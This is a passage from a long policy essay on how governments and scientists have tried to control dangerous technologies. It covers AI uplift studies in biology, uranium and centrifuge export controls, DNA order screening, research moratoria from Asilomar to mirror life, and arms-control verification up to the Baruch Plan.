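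AI models might also reduce the need for skill by giving beginners expert advice. Two controlled studies from February 2026 tested this and got very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did biology tasks on a computer. Their accuracy was about 5% with ordinary internet access and over 17% when they also had AI models. AI helped on nearly every set of tasks, and often brought novices close to or above the level of human experts. The exception was a test that required long answers about virology, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well.

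*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a physical laboratory. Over several weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the work involved in building a virus, half of them with AI models and half with only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (about 7%) completed the main sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because the novices needed to watch someone perform the techniques.

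This result is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge still protects against misuse than it first seemed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given them wrong advice. At least some of the novices' failures were therefore due to bad instructions, which better models can correct. The models from 2026 that Rodriguez and colleagues tested gave more accurate advice.

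The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do with current models. Some practical barrier probably remains. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. But AI companies are steadily working to replace the tacit knowledge that a government might rely on for protection.

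### Buying up the world's uranium

Governments can also try to control the materials and equipment a rival needs. Control works best when an input has few suppliers and few substitutes, and when outsiders can see who is using it. Uranium, centrifuges, synthetic DNA and the chips that train AI models meet these conditions to different degrees.

Uranium ore seemed a promising material to control in 1944, because no one could make an atomic bomb without uranium and the richest known deposit was a single mine in the Belgian Congo. That June, the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's supply as they could. By the end of the war, according to Ord, the two countries controlled about 90% of the high-grade ore.

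Groves believed that the Soviet Union had very little good uranium ore of its own. This was one reason he predicted that it might take as long as twenty years to build a bomb, when it took four.

Groves was right that uranium was holding the Soviets back. Kurchatov said that the uranium Soviet forces found in Germany had let him start his first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. But Groves wrongly assumed that a shortage of rich ore would last. The Soviet Union mined poorer deposits in Central Asia and took control of mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, with a level of human suffering and expense that no commercial company would have accepted. Low-grade ore is so common that Ord thinks nobody could have controlled it in the long run.

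Enrichment plants were a better target for control than ore. Separating uranium-235 from the common form of the metal took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and copies of the Oak Ridge plants would have been very hard to hide. But this barrier shrank too. During the war, engineers in America, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on the gas centrifuge, which separates the two forms by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Small teams later got it working with fairly minor changes, and Ord estimates that it is about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A centrifuge plant can be small and uses far less electricity than the older plants did, so it is harder for inspectors and spies to find.

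### The suppliers' list and the Khan network

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, seven nuclear suppliers, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

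Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promise to sell listed nuclear goods only if the buyer accepts conditions such as international inspection. An exporter that refused a sale on its own would have lost the business to a competitor, so each had a reason to sell. Agreement was feasible because there were so few exporters, and it helped that members later began telling one another about sales they had refused. But the rules are voluntary, and each government enforces them through its own export laws. Members have also made exceptions, as in 2008, when they exempted India from one of their main conditions after heavy American lobbying.

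Pakistan wanted a bomb to match India's. In 1978 France, under American pressure, backed out of selling it a plant that could have extracted plutonium, but by then Pakistan had another option. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in Amsterdam from 1972 for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. His job gave him access to confidential centrifuge documents. When he went home at the end of 1975, he took copied designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts.

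The supplier information was probably as valuable as the drawings. Pakistan bought components, special metals and electronics from European companies, often legally, because the early export lists did not cover many parts with ordinary industrial uses. Its engineers still needed years to get the machines working reliably. The suppliers' group added a list of dual-use goods only in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much equipment Iraq had bought for its secret programme.

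Khan then became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s he and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

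His customers' results varied widely. Libya bought designs, parts and promises of help, but never enriched any uranium. Iran's own engineers got machines based on the same stolen designs to work after years of effort. Research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, cited by Eden and colleagues, helps explain Libya's failure. Scientists and officials in Libya and Iraq were afraid of their dictators and gave them unrealistic reports of their progress.

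A lack of skill stopped Libya for years while export controls failed to stop its suppliers. The controls failed partly because many companies could make centrifuge parts, and partly because Khan's theft had created a seller that did not follow the group's rules.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies now make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence over the internet and receives the molecules by post. This is useful for developing vaccines, but it could also help someone who wants a dangerous virus and cannot get a sample. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is before shipping.

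Leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the market. Quite a few companies remain outside it, and a malicious buyer needs only one supplier. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that screens may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies that screen can also miss dangerous orders. When researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of them shipped the order.

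AI makes it harder to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, because design software can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening programs had missed many redesigned toxins. The team warned the programs' developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

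Rules on screening DNA orders are still weak. Under a US framework of April 2024, institutions with federal research grants were to buy only from companies that screen. This covered a large group of customers, but private buyers could still go elsewhere. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory and also cover sellers of benchtop machines, which let laboratories make their own DNA instead of ordering it.

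## Scientists pausing their own research

DNA screening can catch dangerous work only when someone places an order. Biologists have sometimes tried to stop such work earlier, by agreeing not to do certain experiments until they understood the risks. A moratorium is an agreed, temporary halt to a defined kind of work, whereas a ban is meant to be permanent. A moratorium can come from a legislature, another part of government or the scientists themselves, and Vermeer thinks the last kind is the most relevant to AI research.

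Moratoria differ in which work they cover, how long they last, who may lift them, and what happens to people who ignore them. A scientist can break a moratorium without realising it if the scope is vague, and an impatient one may decide that it is over if nobody has the authority to lift it.

### The Berg letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They copied this recombinant DNA by putting it into bacteria, usually *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a dangerous new gene might spread.

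Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, but gave up the experiment when colleagues objected. Two years later other scientists were planning similar experiments and asking for the materials. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. By then scientists at a 1973 conference had asked the National Academy of Sciences, which had since made Berg chairman of a committee, to consider the hazards.

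The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee did not ask for a halt to work that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but warned that scientists should not undertake it lightly.

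The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee asked for an international meeting early the next year to discuss both questions. The pause therefore had a narrow scope, an approximate end date and a group of people who could lift it, but no penalty for breaking it. The committee also admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

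Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a violation might have gone unnoticed, but none has come to light.

The letter had much better sponsors than Szilard's 1939 campaign. Its eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, and several others who were already using it. These were the scientists most likely to refuse to pause. They also stood to lose only a few months' work, and could reasonably hope to influence the rules that followed.

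### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were scientists, but lawyers, journalists and government officials came too. Vermeer notes that a Soviet delegation of five attended and eventually joined the consensus.

The participants still knew very little about the hazards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) acknowledged that scientists did not know how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, or whether recombinant DNA would help or hinder them. The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should resume, because they could match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. The precautions would be stricter at first, and scientists would adjust them as they learned more.

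| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that may produce aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
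| High | Making organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The most useful idea was biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory and using DNA carriers that could not move into other hosts. Berg and colleagues expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The participants agreed to give improved strains to anyone who wanted them, which made it easier for a small laboratory to comply than to cheat.

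They kept some experiments on hold: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products.

Agreement was uncertain. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the restrictions unnecessary. Near the end of the meeting, lawyers explained that scientists might have to pay damages if their experiments made someone ill, which reportedly made many participants more receptive to rules.

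The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. These were somewhat stricter than the Asilomar statement and prohibited several kinds of experiment. NIH could now withdraw grants from laboratories that broke the rules. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the episode still led to hostile questions in the Senate.

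NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years, as the evidence became more reassuring. In one set of experiments, scientists in a maximum-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments or moved them to its lowest level of containment.

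The guidelines have lasted, with revisions, for half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. The policy would apply to any institution that accepts NIH money, even for experiments funded by someone else.

### Judges in their own case

No known harm to the public came from the early recombinant DNA work. Supporters of Asilomar treat this as a success, and sceptics treat it as evidence that the worry was needless. Later experiments support the sceptics' view that the risk was small, but nobody had those results in 1974, and it was worth delaying the work for seven months to find out how to proceed.

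A more serious complaint is that the scientists judged their own case. They chose the questions and most of the participants, and had a strong interest in resuming work. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, 14 months after the meeting.

The best reply to the objection that the scientists at Asilomar were self-interested comes from a review in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT, and the city appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to review it. After months of hearings, the board concluded that the work could continue under the NIH rules with a few extra safeguards. This doesn't prove that the scientists at Asilomar were impartial, but it suggests that their self-interest didn't distort the result much.

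Critics also object that the organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg later replied that time was short and that such uses were still speculative. This is a fair defence for omitting the ethics, since nobody could then edit a human embryo, but it is weaker for weapons, because the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme in the same years to make pathogens more dangerous through genetic engineering. It did so despite having signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and containment rules would not stop a government from spreading its organisms deliberately.

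About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, and the organisers largely accepted this criticism. They put biological weapons, artificial intelligence and synthetic cells on the agenda, and invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists alongside biologists. The participants issued separate appeals instead of trying to agree on one set of rules. Holding a wider meeting can answer the charge of self-dealing, but its participants will probably struggle to produce anything as specific as the 1975 table of precautions.

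### Two bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research began after the experiments were finished. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Both men, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for.

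In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but remove the details that would let someone repeat the work. This was secrecy rather than restraint, and it soon proved difficult in practice because health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks would need the missing details, and no system existed for sharing them selectively. NSDD-189, the American government's directive against restricting unclassified research, made such a system hard to create.

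Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 mostly favoured full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier then revised their papers and explained that the modified viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. In March the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He obtained one under protest.

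### From a 60-day pause to a funding ban

While the argument over publication continued, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced on 20 January 2012 a voluntary pause on experiments intended to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They planned to resume after 60 days but waited just over a year, until several governments had announced conditions for the work. The signatories ended the pause themselves, and no outside body judged whether they had achieved its purpose. There was no penalty for breaking the pause, but most of the relevant laboratories had signed, as in 1974, and they observed it.

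The American government imposed the second halt. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents. Staff at one may have been exposed to live anthrax, another sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, but they made it harder to trust assurances about safety. In October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals.

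Estimates of how dangerous such work was varied enormously. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, assumed that a high-containment laboratory had a 0.2% chance each year of infecting one of its workers. They put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Together, these figures imply roughly one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years that a single laboratory does the work. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would be expected less than once in 33 billion years.

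These estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Fouchier was right that an average for all laboratories may overstate the risk at a careful one. But his figure is hard to believe, because even a one-in-a-million chance that he had overlooked a way for the virus to escape would matter far more than the risk he calculated.

The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. Reviewers later approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. The government did not announce these approvals, and the public learned of them from journalists in early 2019.

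The COVID-19 pandemic, and the unresolved argument over whether it began in a laboratory, made the subject far more political. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research until a new policy was ready. NIH began carrying out the order in June. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the order halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

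The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, introduced on 20 July 2026, lists seven research outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that seeks any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if that research could seriously harm society. Research that only might meet this definition can go ahead after a single independent board has reviewed it. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

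The policy is closer to a ban than a moratorium, because the government states that such research should not happen "in any circumstance" and sets no end date. The old reviews focused on listed agents or likely pandemic pathogens, but the new definition can apply to any pathogen. The policy doesn't cover private laboratories that take no federal money, although officials intend to explore further laws. Work done purely on computers, including the design of new organisms, is also mostly exempt.

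The breadth of the definition worries even some supporters of tighter rules. According to Huxiu, Lipsitch said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of banning the work.

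Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance for researchers. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps all flagged projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements. The tuberculosis projects suggest why the guidance needs precise wording. The Berg committee named two types of experiment that any molecular biologist could recognise. A scientist in 2026 must instead predict whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences".

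### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations may inherit the change, whereas most gene therapies alter cells in one patient. Heritable editing became a realistic prospect around 2013, when scientists developed CRISPR.

Scientists from several countries met in Washington in December 2015 to discuss heritable editing of the human genome. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, chaired the meeting. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue, provided nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy.

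The statement had a clear scope but no time limit or penalty, and nobody was responsible for deciding when society had reached a consensus.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, though established methods could have prevented their father from infecting them. Scientists almost everywhere condemned him. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

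He Jiankui's experiment was a nearly pure case of the unilateralist's curse, since thousands of people had the necessary equipment and one of them went ahead. But Vermeer points out that other researchers knew what he was doing and did not stop him. Several had doubts, and some tried to talk him out of it, but the 2015 statement named nobody they could report to.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed that governments voluntarily forbid all clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement among its own people. Supporters hoped this would give governments time while leaving the final decision to each country.

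Other leading scientists thought a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful, since many countries already prohibited the practice. Reports by national academies in 2020 and the World Health Organization in 2021 recommended oversight and criteria for any future use, but not a moratorium. The practical difference was small at first, because nobody could yet meet the academies' criteria. It may matter more later, because a determined company could work towards meeting them.

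In May 2025, three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and firms called for a ten-year international moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. They had their own interest in this, because a scandal over edited babies could damage public support for treatments that affect only the patient. Later that year, American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing, one with about $30 million from investors. For now they cannot legally sell it in the United States, because Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications since 2015. The restriction is part of annual spending legislation, so Congress has to renew it each year.

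### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed versions, which have the same parts but mirror-image shapes, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins are built from molecules of one hand and DNA from molecules of the other. Chemists can already make the reverse versions of some molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these reversed molecules.

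Several synthetic biologists had considered building a mirror cell an attractive long-term goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, abandoned her own work towards it after studying the risks. In December 2024, she and 37 other scientists published a warning. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, because immune systems detect ordinary bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

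The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless new evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to pay for attempts to create them. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate among the signatories, thinks mirror life is still some way off, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years.

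The warning attracted support quickly. Its sponsors arranged meetings to examine the evidence, including ones at the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which cannot bind governments or laboratories, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 ended federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to Huxiu, no government had yet passed a law against creating them.

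The synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists find it harder to agree on which earlier steps to forbid. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, could produce mirror medicines much more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to creating a mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop before building one, while others think a prohibition now would block valuable chemistry because of an organism that may be decades away.

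### Before anyone depends on the work

Scientists can pause work on mirror life more easily than work on embryo editing or bird flu, largely because few people would lose anything by stopping. No company sells a product that requires a mirror bacterium, and few scientists have built their careers on making one. Those who had begun could move to related work. Most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without creating an organism. The reward for going ahead alone is still small, so in terms of the two games described earlier, a laboratory that trusts the others has little reason to defect.

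The reward for continuing through a pause grows as a field develops, because scientists acquire students, grants and reputations that depend on the work, and investors expect a return. Each new laboratory is also another that might refuse to pause. The recombinant DNA pause ended in February 1975, before anyone had founded a company to exploit the technique. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by bacteria, and a worldwide halt would have been far harder to arrange. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their experiments when the first H5N1 dispute began, so a pause could delay only later ones.

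Scientists who act early know less about the danger, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, change has become difficult. The Berg committee dealt with this by keeping its pause short and using the time to design precautions. That approach suits mirror life less well, because a mirror organism might be impossible to recall once released and nobody can safely test its effects in the open. The 2024 warning therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed.

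Holding back has been fairly easy so far, however, because no laboratory can build a mirror bacterium today. Scientists have given up only the attempt to build one. Holding back will be harder if someone makes a mirror ribosome and the remaining steps start to look like a few years' work.

| Case | Scope | Length | Who may lift it | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment | About seven months | An international meeting of scientists | No formal penalty |
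| H5N1, 2012–13 | Making the virus spread more easily among mammals | Planned for 60 days, lasted a year | The researchers who had signed | No formal penalty |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Three years | The US government | Loss of funding |
| US suspension and ban, from 2025 | Seven outcomes, for any pathogen | No end date | The US government | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
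| Heritable editing, from 2015 | Use in patients, but not laboratory research | Until it is safe and society agrees | Nobody named | Depends on national law; prison in China |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Creating mirror organisms | Until evidence shows it is safe | Nobody named | Loss of US federal funding since 2026 |

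## Treaties not to build, and the problem of checking them

The recombinant DNA pause held without inspectors, but a biologist who cheated could have gained only a few months' lead. A government that gives up a weapon takes a larger risk, because a rival that secretly keeps the weapon might win a war with it. Governments therefore usually want verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

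*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection, the obvious way to check a treaty, is also the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help their own government attack. An inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns the base's layout and the strength of its defences.

### Too little inspection or too much

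Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a government would gain 3 by cheating on a treaty undetected and would lose 1 if inspectors caught it. If they catch cheating with probability *d*, the average gain from cheating is

3(1 − *d*) − *d* = 3 − 4*d*.

This falls to zero when *d* is 3/4, so the government has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection is at least 75%.

Suppose the treaty is worth 2 to this government, and each 10 percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 0.3. Inspections that reach 75% would expose secrets worth 2.25, so the government refuses them. It would accept inspections up to about 67%, but those would not reassure the other side. If each 10 points exposed secrets worth only 0.2, the loss at 75% would be 1.5 and a deal would be possible. The table shows this and three other changes that would make a deal possible.

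| Change to the example | Detection that inspectors must supply | Cost in exposed secrets | Value of the treaty | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 points | 2.25 | 2 | No |
| Each 10 points costs 0.2 | 75 points | 1.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Getting caught costs 2 | 60 points | 1.8 | 2 | Yes |
| Satellites supply 30 points | 45 points | 1.35 | 2 | Yes |
| The treaty offers extra benefits | 75 points | 2.25 | 2.5 | Yes |

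Coe and Vaynman's own model works similarly but runs over many periods. In each period a state can spend *k* on developing a weapon, with probability λ of success. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the other state still notices the attempt with probability τ. An agreement that relies only on outside observation, such as spies and satellites, is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

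*S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if the other state caught and punished it. δ reduces the value of later outcomes. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. The quicker a weapon is to build and the more it shifts the balance of power, the better the detection has to be.

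Inspections raise τ, but they add a second condition. The inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or start arming than keep the agreement.

In this model, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn whether a state was cheating but nothing else of military use. With enough inspectors, detection would be almost certain, and an honest state would have no reason to keep them out. So in the model, distrust alone can't explain why arms control fails.

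Dual-use technology makes the problem worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises two reasons from work by Vaynman and Volpe. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to tell them apart, and if the technology is part of many other activities, inspectors will see more that is unrelated to the treaty.

### How often rivals agree

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" but do not count the agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, or roughly two every three years, which is only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Voluntary agreements between real rivals are fewer, because the total includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states that got along fairly well. The total also leaves out governments' failed attempts to reach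 an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman studied why attempts at arms control fail, using three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them without inspectors. But a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and checking for this would have required inspectors inside the factory. Britain opposed such inspections because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. A British minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and his colleagues worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

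Iraq had suspended its programmes to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

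In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections that American officials privately disliked. The talks failed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in an appendix that the Soviet Union had another reason, besides the inspections, to reject the freeze, which would have locked in an American lead. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries signed the SALT I agreement, which limited launchers instead of the missiles that satellites couldn't see.

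The second comparison is with medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Its officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. They began calling the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because even a breakfast cereal plant might be inspected. American engineers found a narrower solution. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. A sensor at the factory gate could measure the second stage through the closed canister and identify a banned missile without revealing details of a permitted one. This solution helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

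Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections were less dangerous than they had thought. They concluded that their generals were mostly hiding disorganisation, which was embarrassing but of little use to an enemy. Vaynman's book gives political change a larger role. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't negotiate, but an upheaval such as Gorbachev's rise can create enough doubt to make a strictly monitored agreement worth trying. The two explanations are compatible, since new leaders can judge the same secrets differently.

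### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control began when only the United States had them. In early 1946 Oppenheimer and other advisers drew up a plan for the US State Department, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after the two men who oversaw it. The advisers concluded that inspection alone would not work, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority.

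International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would have broken the rules, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large head start if the system collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch made the plan tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. The first step would be a survey of Soviet nuclear resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and the plan set no date for it to stop making them. The United States could therefore have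 learned a great deal about the Soviet programme and then withdrawn, having given up very little.

Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining power came from how little the Americans knew about its uranium and its scientific progress. He said Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

Baruch presented his plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, under which the United States, rather than the Soviet Union, would have to expose itself first. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Governments would consider how to check the ban only after it was in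 force, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

In December the commission voted ten to none for Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. As the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains, the proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

Secrecy hampered the American side throughout. Groves controlled much of the information about the bomb and used it to win arguments, since few opponents could check what he said. He persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last for many years, which made a compromise seem less urgent. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviets could catch up much sooner, but secrecy rules had kept them from making their case widely. Even military planners lacked information. In January 1946 they drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities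 that called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves, though the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

That small number was worth keeping secret, much like how little Britain had. Negotiations might have revealed both the number and the effort to buy up the world's uranium. Then the spy scandal of early 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything. The public's views had never been very consistent. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, and 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

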